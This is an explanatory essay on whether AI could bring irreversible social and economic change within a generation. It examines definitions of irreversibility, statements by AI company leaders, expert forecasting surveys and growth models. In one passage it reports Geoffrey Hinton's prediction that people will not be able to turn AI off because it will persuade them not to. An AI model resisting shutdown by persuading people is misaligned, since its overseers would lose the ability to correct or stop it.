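# Irreversible social and economic change from AI within a generation: what forecasters claim and how their forecasts can be judged

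## What would it mean for AI to change society irreversibly within a generation?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a family of computer techniques for tasks that otherwise take human intelligence, such as translating a contract, proving a theorem or steering a robot. Many researchers, economists, company leaders and politicians expect it to change the economy, government and daily life over the next 20 to 30 years, roughly a generation. Some also expect that people will be unable to undo these changes. That is a separate forecast, and evidence that AI will change society is not enough to support it.

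Public statements on the subject are often too vague to test. On 18 November 2026 South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, told an AI conference in San Jose that the world was entering an era of technological change that "will fundamentally transform economies, industries, institutions and societies". Nobody could check that claim in 2051, because it leaves open what will change, by how much and by when, whether AI will have been the cause, and whether the change will last.

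An economy can change in ways that have little to do with one another. Arguments about AI often refer to three measures. The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work rather than for owning land, machines or software. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it grows when an economy makes more from the same inputs. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. AI could raise total factor productivity and lower the labour share while barely changing participation.

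Productivity, measured as output per hour, can rise because of a boom in building data centres, before firms have learned to do anything better. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) splits productivity growth into contributions from better-skilled workers, more or better equipment per worker, and total factor productivity, which is the remainder. In the United States, equipment added about 0.3 percentage points a year in the 2010s and about 0.9 a year from 2023, while total factor productivity improved only modestly.

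Syverson (2026) considers a rise in annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2%. Over 25 years, productivity would grow by about 45% at the lower rate and about 72% at the higher one. Some people would call that difference a transformation and others a period of strong growth, so a forecaster has to say how large a change counts as transformative.

The cause is harder to identify. Syverson points out that the recent acceleration in US productivity growth began when AI investment was still small relative to the economy, and that its start coincided with a burst of new businesses and job changes during the pandemic. AI may be contributing by now, and Syverson thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts. Still, someone who predicted that AI would speed up productivity growth in these years could have been right about the speedup even if AI didn't cause it.

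On duration, Britain's minister for AI went a little further than Ramaphosa, speaking of a technological revolution "whose consequences will be felt for generations" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Long-lasting consequences don't show that a change is irreversible. People feel the consequences of wars long after the wars end, and a change may last for centuries because nobody wants to undo it, even though people could.

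### Irreversible for whom, and for how long?

The most useful definition comes from environmental economics. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) treats reversibility as a matter of degree, with irreversibility at the far end. By this definition, a change is irreversible when its effects last a long time, revoking it is impossible or extremely costly, and nothing can substitute for what people have lost.

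If AI translation ended human translation as a trade, the effects might well last. Reviving the trade would be expensive, but possible as long as people could still learn languages. Whether the loss has an equivalent depends on what people valued. Verbruggen's scheme accounts for this by letting substitutability vary with the weight people give to a thing's function and to the thing itself. AI translation is a substitute for a company that wants its contracts in Portuguese, but not for someone who thinks it matters that a person translates a poem.

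"Long-lasting" also needs a specified duration. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) examined 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of these concepts and found that 74.7% did not define them. Where the meaning was clear, researchers meant either a terminal event, such as the extinction of a species, or a change that is irreversible relative to a timescale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses the second meaning. Its latest glossary calls a state irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that timescale.

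"Within a generation" sets a deadline for the change to arrive but doesn't specify how long it must last to count as irreversible. If the labour share of income collapsed by 2045 and recovered by 2085, a person who started work in 2045 would spend a whole career under the new conditions, while a historian might see the collapse as long but temporary.

The climate panel's reference to natural recovery does not apply to societies, however. Ice can regrow on its own, but a parliament that has lost its powers gets them back only if people act. A definition of irreversible social change therefore has to specify who might act to reverse it and with what means.

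Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, start from Verbruggen's conditions and call a change "practically irreversible" if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. They say "practically" because it is very difficult to be sure that anything is irreversible in theory. Technology can cause such change by making people dependent on it. Abolishing electricity now, for example, would very likely cause a catastrophic loss of life, since hospitals and trade run on it. Technology can also change incentives permanently, as nuclear weapons changed how great powers weigh going to war.

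Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone connect irreversible change to two older ideas, path dependence and lock-in. Path dependence means that earlier events limit which outcomes are possible or practical later. Lock-in is path dependence so strong that changing course is extremely difficult. Their example is the QWERTY keyboard, which was first patented in 1878 and is still standard, although many people think its layout is poor.

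The QWERTY keyboard also shows an ambiguity in the definition. Any motivated group could switch to another layout next week, but it couldn't easily get everyone else to switch. QWERTY is therefore reversible if reversing a change means escaping it oneself, but if it means restoring the earlier state for everyone, QWERTY and a great many other customs may well be practically irreversible. Forecasters have to specify which meaning they are using.

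The definition depends on what groups are able to do, so it depends on politics as well as technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of mass surveillance, which a state with enough money can already carry out. It could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent, but they think that depends more on political factors than on technological ones. If two countries installed the same cameras and software, the change would be practically irreversible only in a country where no court, new government or anyone else outside the ruling group had the power to switch them off.

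Motivated groups can also gain new means of reversing a change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that very advanced AI might erase inequalities between nations that colonialism left behind and that had seemed permanent, though it might equally deepen them. A change that is practically irreversible at one date may therefore be reversible later. Predicting that a change made in 2045 will be permanent implies that people will be unable to undo it even with the tools of 2080, which seems to me a much stronger claim than "irreversible" usually conveys.

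### How broad and how extreme?

Irreversible changes differ in breadth (how many parts of life they affect) and extremity (how large they are for their time). Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use these two dimensions to distinguish three levels of AI.

| Level | What the AI could bring about | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
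| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Change of the same breadth, extreme enough to shift measures of human progress and well-being radically, or to reverse trends that once looked irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

The table says "could" because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each level by the technology's potential, since nobody can be certain of its effects in advance. A forecast that transformative AI will exist by 2040 could therefore come true even if society has barely changed by then. The levels also don't have to follow one another. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare but did not lead, at least directly, to broader change, and a radical innovation might skip the smaller effects that would have served as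 a warning.

Other authors use "transformative AI" differently. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that sets off a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger, in a much shorter time. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) repeats this definition, which corresponds to the radical level in the table. Economists have looked for a measurable threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal use AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical rate. Their paper, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, sets out nine areas for study, including growth, income distribution and decision-making power.

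If the historical rate is roughly 1% a year, the threshold is 3% to 5%. After 25 years at those rates, an economy would get 2.1 to 3.4 times as much from the same inputs, compared with 1.3 times at the old rate. The economists' definition does not require this change to be permanent. An economy could pass the threshold for ten years, drop back to 1%, and still have had transformative AI in their sense. For Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, permanence is central. Two people can therefore both predict "transformative AI" without noticing that they disagree about whether anything irreversible will happen.

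### Inevitable, large, fast and harmful

"Irreversible" is also sometimes confused with "inevitable", which describes a change that can't be prevented rather than one that can't be undone. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) distinguishes writers who think a transformation by AI is bound to come from writers who think it only likely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil belongs to the first group and derives the transformation from a general law of accelerating progress. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes it conditional on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible at all. Either could be right about whether the transformation will come and leave open whether people could later change course. Narayan's remark "I won't promise that we can stop change" is also about whether change will come. A change can be hard to reverse without having been inevitable. For example,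 typewriters could have had a different keyboard layout, but QWERTY is now very hard to replace.

Large changes can reverse. After the Second World War, rich countries had about a generation of rapid productivity growth. Sytsma recounts that this growth slowed sharply across the developed world in the early 1970s and has mostly not returned to its earlier highs. Much of the wealth it had created remained. People who forecast growth should therefore specify whether they expect the growth rate or the resulting wealth to last.

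Speed is a separate matter again. Electrification took decades, and it is about as hard to reverse as anything people have done.

A change can also be harmful without being permanent. Narayan recalls that Britain created a factory inspectorate in 1833, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills, because earlier laws had done little for the children who worked there. The inspectors went after the treatment of the children and left the mills running. Racial and gender bias in AI systems can do serious damage to the people it affects, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone exclude it from their levels because humanity has made progress against such bias over the past century, so they consider it reversible to a significant extent.

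Human extinction is the extreme case of irreversible change. It would meet all of Verbruggen's conditions, and nobody would be left to attempt a reversal. People would survive lower wages, a captured state or the loss of a profession and might undo them, so it is an open question whether those changes would be permanent.

### Three dates that forecasts run together

Forecasts about AI often give a single year for a process with several stages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three stages. A capability exists once the first system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when firms and individuals use the capability in common products or routine work. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national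 security or relations between states become measurable at a significant scale.

Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last. A computer scientist may predict that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, will arrive by 2030. An economist may predict no major effect on labour until 2045. Sarma and colleagues point out that both may be correct.

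The gaps between the stages have sometimes been long. American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s, but national productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s. Sytsma explains that early buyers put an electric motor where the steam engine had been and carried on as before. The gains came when firms rearranged whole factories around machines that no longer had to stand near a central source of power.

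AI may spread faster than earlier technologies. Companies can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable systems might help with their own deployment, and they warn against assuming that the old gaps will hold. The ChatGPT figure, though, covers only the step from capability to use, and we can infer little from it about how long a hospital or a tax office needs to reorganise its work. That step can also be slow, since a developer may hold a system back for legal or strategic reasons.

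A 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much the choice of stage can matter. The median respondent gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, the median date was 2116. A generation counted from 2026 ends between 2046 and 2056, so the first date falls within it, while the second is at least 60 years too late. The gap between the two dates is not a reliable measure of the delay between the stages, because it changed so much in one year. The 2022 medians were 2060 and 2164, so the gap shrank from 104 years to 69. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of such differences to the wording of the questions.

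The change becomes irreversible once no motivated group could reverse it, and none of these three dates marks that point. It might come long after the effects show up in statistics, if institutions adapt slowly and keep their old powers in the meantime. It might also come earlier. Narayan notes that developers distribute increasingly capable models openly, and once thousands of people hold copies of a model, no government can recall them all, even if productivity figures have not yet changed.

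## Who forecasts such change, and with what numbers?

The heads of the leading AI companies make some of the boldest forecasts, and they often use words that suggest permanence while arguing only that the change will be large and fast. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return, so the metaphor implies that humanity can't go back, but the essay doesn't argue for that. Altman expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s and "whole classes of jobs" to go away. He also expects people to find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution, and to change the social contract gradually over a few decades. His plainest claim of permanence covers only the writing of computer code, which he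 says "will never be the same".

In March 2026 Altman suggested that gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, might plummet in a "forever deflationary world" (Fortune, 2026). Prices would presumably keep falling as AI made things cheaper. If so, GDP would be a poor test of his forecast, because it could fall during a period of abundance as well as during a collapse. In its policy proposals, OpenAI assumes that people will keep some control over the outcome. In April its global affairs team put forward ideas for democratic debate, such as public wealth funds and shorter working weeks (Fortune, 2026). Amir reports in *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* that the company's leaders have also rejected complete automation as a goal.

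Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In May 2025 he described to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10% a year and 20% of people don't have jobs. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented as a warning to the world, he repeated his prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also suggested that sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year may be possible. An economy growing 10% a year would be almost 11 times as large after 25 years, and one growing 20% a year about 95 times as large.

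Those numbers describe the size and speed of change. Amodei comes closer to discussing permanence when he explains why workers might not recover this time. Earlier technologies, he argues, took over only a small part of what people can do, so people could move to other tasks. He is most direct about politics, writing that some uses of AI by autocrats amount to an attempt to impose "a totalitarian state from which they can't escape". But he is describing a danger, and he says near the start of the essay that he doesn't mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood".

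In May 2026, Lichtenberg's *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* reported that Amodei was changing his narrative. A month later Amodei still saw "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he fears an economy "stuck on the hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting" that could be very hard to unstick. Of all these statements by company heads, this comes nearest to a forecast of irreversible economic change, though it has no date or numerical probability. Job loss could also be permanent without extreme inequality being so. Amodei proposes that governments respond to a permanent fall in the demand for labour by taxing AI companies or capital gains and paying people an income, which could reduce inequality even if the jobs never returned. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) likewise treats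 sharing the gains as the central challenge, which suggests that they can be shared.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in 2023 over his fears about the technology. In *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution* (2025), he writes that AI may be comparable to the Industrial Revolution but much faster, and that it is likely to replace most jobs that consist of mundane intellectual labour. He says most experts believe that AI will become much smarter than humans at almost everything within 20 years. He adds that "We won't be able to turn it off", because it will persuade people not to. This would fit Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition of practical irreversibility, since people would still have the means to reverse the change but would no longer want to.

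### What economists, AI experts and superforecasters expect by 2050

In these statements Altman, Amodei and Hinton give no numerical probability of permanent change. The fullest source for distributions of forecasts is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the US economy. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate prediction. Most earned the name by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The survey took about eight hours on average and covered 2030 and 2050.

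Karger and colleagues wanted to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy, so they described three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student, does half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and unloads dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it does almost all freelance programming jobs that would take such a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. A capability counts only if AI performs it as cheaply and reliably as people. The scenarios do not specify how widely firms use AI.

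On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% on average, and the public gave it 18.1%. Individual economists differed widely, with a quarter giving the slow scenario less than 17% and another quarter giving it 60% or more.

Respondents then made an overall forecast for each economic measure, based on everything they believed about AI and the rest of the world. They also made conditional forecasts of what would happen if a given scenario came true. The table gives the medians for 2050. Growth is the annual average for 2045 to 2049. The ranges run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th, so a typical respondent saw an 80% chance that the outcome would fall inside them.

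| Group | Growth: overall | Growth: rapid scenario | Participation: overall | Participation: rapid scenario | Wealth share of top tenth: overall | Wealth share: rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) | 58.3% | 55.0% (45.5–61%) | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) | 60.0% | 54.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) | 58.2% | 54.6% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
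| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) | 60.0% | 57.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The range for participation comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study with the same title. The economists' pooled wealth forecasts across all scenarios have a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, so the 80% forecast in the rapid scenario is less than one standard deviation above their overall median. For comparison, growth has recently averaged 2.4%, participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025, and the top tenth of households held 71.2% of wealth in 2023.

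No group's median comes near Amodei's growth rates. Even when AI experts assume the rapid scenario, in which machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030, their 90th percentile for growth is 9.3%, just short of his lower figure. Economists expect unemployment of only 6% in that scenario, partly because people who stop looking for work lower the participation rate and aren't counted as unemployed. Their median forecast for total factor productivity growth in the same scenario is 2.5% a year, against about 1% now. This is below the threshold Brynjolfsson and colleagues set for transformative AI, which is three to five times the historical rate.

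But the economists' forecasts do differ from official projections. Their overall growth forecast for the late 2040s is higher than the two long-run forecasts, 1.3% and 1.6%, that Karger and colleagues compare it with. Their overall forecast for labor force participation is almost four percentage points below the Congressional Budget Office's forecast of about 62%.

Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for roughly 10 million lost jobs in the rapid scenario. The economists' median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 is 59.2% in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one. Across about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that 4.2-point difference comes to some 11 million people, which the researchers round down. The difference is only a rough measure of AI's effect, because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways too.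 The researchers also pool the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario and find about a 14% chance that participation falls below 45%, which would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

The economists also expect labour's share of output to fall from 55% to 45% in the rapid scenario, while median household income rises from about $81,000 to $100,000 after inflation. *Groupthink*, a blog post that a linguist drafted with the help of AI, objects that nothing explains how both could happen. Economic growth largely explains it. In the rapid scenario, the economy would be about 2.3 times its present size by 2050, so total pay would rise by more than 80% even with labour's smaller share. That is easily enough for the median household to gain 24%. The median would stagnate only if nearly all the extra pay went to people near the top.

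### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

Suppose two economists both expect growth of 5% if AI progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%. Their overall forecasts are 2.3% and 3.5%, and the 1.2-point gap comes entirely from their views about how likely rapid AI progress is. Now suppose they agree on a 20% chance of rapid progress and on 2% growth without it, but one expects 3% growth in the rapid case and the other 9%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.4%, which is also a 1.2-point gap, but it comes from their views about how much rapid progress would affect the economy.

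In *Forecasts of AI and Economic Growth* (2025), Tom Cunningham argued that real disagreements are mostly of the first kind. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," he wrote. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They fitted a probability distribution to each respondent's forecasts, pooled the distributions, and divided the variance, a measure of how widely the forecasts spread, into parts. If Y is the outcome, such as growth in 2030, and S is the scenario, then

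Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the average spread within a scenario. The second is the spread between the scenarios' expected outcomes. Each term can be split further into individual forecasters' uncertainty and the differences between forecasters.

For the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, disagreement between forecasters within a scenario accounts for 16.1% of the variance, and disagreement about the scenarios themselves accounts for 0.3%. For participation in 2050, the figures are 39.7% and 0.2%. The rest is the forecasters' own uncertainty, which makes up over 80% of the variance for growth in 2030. A typical economist is therefore much less sure of the answer than the narrow cluster of medians suggests.

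These results are evidence against Cunningham's view, but weaker evidence than the ratios suggest. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people reading the same scenario may have imagined different AI systems, in which case some disagreement about AI would look like disagreement about economics. They think this effect was small because the written explanations described broadly similar capabilities.

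The method also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave full ranges only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario. Disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore counts as disagreement about economics. This probably matters little for the forecasts of growth in 2030. The economists' medians in the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, and a rough calculation from the spread of their probabilities suggests the merger explains about a tenth of the 16.1%.

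The forecasts for 2050 have a bigger problem, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and leave the next 20 years open. Two economists who both assume rapid progress by 2030 may differ about participation in 2050 because one expects AI to keep improving and the other expects it to stall. The method would count this disagreement about AI, too, as one about economics.

Cunningham could also be right about people outside the sample studied by Karger and colleagues, who concede that it may not include those with the most extreme expectations of AI. Economists might disagree with one another mainly about economics, but with Altman or Amodei mainly about AI.

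### Who answered, and what the questions left out

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, about 3%, completed the survey. Only two of the economists in the final sample came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Those who took part were younger, less experienced, and more often male and European than those invited. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for experience and continent. Weighting can't correct for an interest in AI, however, and people willing to spend a working day on such a survey may have unusual views about AI.

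A second limit is that Karger and colleagues cap growth at 10% in the pooled distributions so that a few extreme answers don't dominate the variance. The cap doesn't affect the medians in the table, but the 90th percentile of the AI experts' pooled forecasts reaches it for both 2030 and 2050, and some experts predicted growth well above it. The pooled results therefore show how much probability lies above 10%, but not how likely these experts think explosive growth of 30% a year is, though no group's median is close to that rate.

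*Groupthink* argues that all three scenarios are too optimistic about AI, and that literature reviews at a graduate student's level by 2030 would be moderate progress rather than slow. Amodei wrote that by June 2026 AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies, which weakens this objection, at least for programming. *Groupthink* also criticises the survey for asking members of the public to guess how a panel of experts would judge AI in 2030 instead of giving their own view. This criticism seems fair, and the problem makes the public's answers harder to interpret than the economists'. Karger and colleagues themselves suggest that the historical data shown in the survey may have drawn people's forecasts towards the past.

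The main limit of these forecasts for judging irreversibility is that the researchers never asked whether the changes would last. In the rapid scenario, economists expect the top tenth's share of wealth to rise from 75% in 2030 to 80% in 2050, while labor force participation keeps falling. But a 20-year trend can reverse. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the richest tenth of US households last held 80% of wealth in 1939. By 1985 their share was about 63%. Participation was also below 60% in the 1960s, and it rose as women took paid jobs in large numbers. A forecaster who thinks AI would make either level irreversible has to explain why the forces that reversed it before would not do so again.

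When the study asked about policy, economists expected a retraining programme to raise participation by one percentage point by 2030 in the rapid scenario. That is nearly half of the 2.2-point gap between their forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios, so they thought retraining could undo a good part of the early damage. They gave the United States only a 10% chance of adopting such a programme by the end of 2026. Several also doubted that retraining could keep up if AI advanced faster than people could learn. On this view, whether a fall in participation is irreversible in practice depends partly on how soon governments act.

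### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers have mostly answered the narrower question of when machines will be able to do what people do. The median dates in the previous section, 2047 for outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated it as the latest large survey of its kind. They also note that framing the same question differently can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

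Other methods now give earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report central estimates in the 2030s for artificial general intelligence, both from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power. Some heads of AI companies expect it within one to four years. The 2047 median is therefore better evidence of what researchers believed in 2023 than of what they believe now. Hinton's 20 years, counted from the end of 2025, would end in 2045, just before that median.

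A panel that questions the same people repeatedly can track such changes better than surveys years apart. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers every month for three years. Karger and colleagues compared its results from February 2026 with their own. The panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were almost the same. If economic forecasts depended mainly on beliefs about AI, they should have differed too. This offers some support for the view that forecasters disagree more about economics than about AI, but the comparison involves two different samples and is only a first indication.

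Even a reliable date for the full automation of labour would not show whether the change would be permanent. Employers might automate every job by 2060, and a later generation might decide to reserve some jobs for people. Whether that generation could do this depends on who controls the machines and the law by then, and AI researchers have no special expertise in that.

### Different readings of the same history

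Forecasters disagree widely about what capable AI would do, and learning more about AI may not bring them together. Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mainly about the history of technology, and much less about AI itself. They call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". The two camps disagree about whether intelligence requires biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and how technology progresses over the long run.

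In 2005 Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). He accepts that every technology eventually levels off, but he holds that each one builds on those before it and rises more steeply, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. His forecast depends heavily on this assumption. Someone who shares it can dismiss any limit in today's AI, expecting a new technology to take over when the current one stalls. A sceptic can agree with Kurzweil about every existing chip and model and still deny that the pattern will continue.

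The historian Henry Adams drew a similar curve before Kurzweil. He derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled and extended it to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. His failure shows how easily a real trend can lead to an absurd forecast, though it doesn't refute Kurzweil, who uses different data.

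The statements by Altman, Amodei and the surveyed economists fit Fisher and Severini's account quite well. Altman takes the industrial revolution as evidence that people will find new work. Amodei thinks this precedent may not hold, because AI can replace far more human abilities. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity slowly, as electrification, cars and personal computers did over decades. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Hinton has attributed part of his pessimism to being "mildly depressed".

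Still, some of the dispute is about how capable AI will become. Amodei bases his timing on more than ten years of measurements showing that AI systems became more capable as developers used more computing power. Forecasters on both sides will be able to see within a few years whether new models continue that trend. They will have to wait much longer to learn whether people who lose their jobs to AI find other work, and until then both sides will keep citing the industrial revolution as evidence.

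## How could AI change growth and wages for good?

Economists who disagree about AI and growth often start from the same equation and part ways over whether production will always need people. The equation is

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Y is a country's annual output. K is its capital, such as machines, buildings and software, and L is the work people do. A is total factor productivity, and the exponent a is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about a third.

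While labour is scarce, this equation allows only modest growth. If firms double their capital but the number of workers stays the same, output rises by 26%. Doubling output takes eight times as much capital, all of which wears out and needs replacing. Saving more therefore makes a country richer only up to a point, and lasting growth in output per worker has to come from A. If A rises by 1% a year, output per worker eventually grows by about 1.5% a year, because better methods also make some extra capital worthwhile.

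Now suppose machines could do all of labour's tasks. A new machine would also be a new worker, so capital would never run short of hands. The exponent on K rises to one and L drops out:

Y = A K

Here A is simply what a unit of capital produces in a year. If people invest a fraction s of output and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate

g = sA − d

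If an economy's yearly output is a third of its capital, and it invests a quarter of that output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, it grows by 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3% a year. This is close to the surveyed economists' median growth forecast under rapid AI progress, and far from explosive. Replacing labour keeps growth from slowing as capital accumulates, but the growth rate depends on A, the output per unit of capital. If better machines doubled A, the economy would grow 11.7% a year and after 25 years would be about 16 times its original size instead of 2.3 times. Growth of 30% a year would require A to be slightly more than four times its original value.

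In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the main models and conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically. They expect A to rise once machines can replace workers, because labour would no longer be the constraint and improving machines would become more profitable than saving labour. If A rose by 2% a year in the example, growth would reach 8.7% after 25 years and about 17% after 50.

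Natural resources would slow this less than one might expect, because they account for less than 5% of income today. If their share stayed at 5%, output would in the long run grow 20 times as fast as total factor productivity, so productivity growth of 1% a year would support output growth of 20% a year. Trammell and Korinek accept that resources could eventually become a tighter limit, but probably only after a long period of acceleration.

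### What if machines also do the research?

Researchers raise A by finding better methods, and ideas seem to get harder to find. A common way to write this is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once, and β measures how much harder progress gets as technology advances. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ is about a third of β. On that estimate, research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep productivity growing by 1% a year.

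If machines do the research, R grows with the stock of machines. Better technology raises output, some of the output goes into more machines, and these improve technology further. Growth accelerates without limit if the added research more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If production still needs people, this happens when λ is greater than β. Productivity might then double in 20 years, again in the next 10 and again in the next 5, and in the equation it would reach infinity in year 40. No real economy can do that, so something outside the equation would have to stop the process.

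With λ at a third of β, automated research alone would not cause such an explosion. Trammell and Korinek report higher ratios of about 3/5 after allowing for a fall in the average researcher's ability, more than 1 for software, and about 5 for semiconductors. Whether automated research could cause an explosion across the whole economy therefore depends largely on whether the ratio in other industries rises toward that of the chip industry.

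Automating production as well makes an explosion easier, because more of each discovery's benefit is reinvested in machines. The condition becomes λ/(1−a) > β. If research is fully automated, growth accelerates without limit once a passes two-thirds, about twice its present value, even at Bloom's ratio of a third. At a = 1, any positive λ is enough.

Growth could also surge only briefly. Trammell and Korinek calculate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as a brain. The stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months. But experiments may have to be done one after another, and some knowledge comes only from making and using things. Firms may also refuse to pay for a discovery that a rival will overtake within months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in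 *Explosive growth from AI automation*, weigh objections of this kind and find explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but they don't think anyone should be highly confident of it.

### Why did Acemoglu's estimate come out so low?

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, got a very different answer in 2024. He multiplied the share of economic activity that AI affects by the average cost saving. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on his first draft, this gave a total factor productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowered the ten-year figure to less than 0.55% after allowing for tasks that AI would find harder to learn. He was still using roughly that figure in June 2026, with about 5% of tasks affected, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate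 Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. A gain of 0.71% from 5% of tasks implies an average cost saving of about 14% on those tasks.

The models of explosive growth assume that machines do all tasks rather than 5% of them. But larger inputs alone would not make Acemoglu's calculation produce explosive growth, because it has no loop in which higher output funds machines that do research and raise output again. If AI affected 40% of the economy and saved 30% on each task, the calculation would give a gain of 12% over ten years, or about 1.1 points a year. If AI affected every task and halved its cost, the gain would be 50% over the decade, with no further gain after that. MIT Sloan quotes Acemoglu as writing that his estimate would change considerably only if AI affected more tasks or were better at making discoveries.

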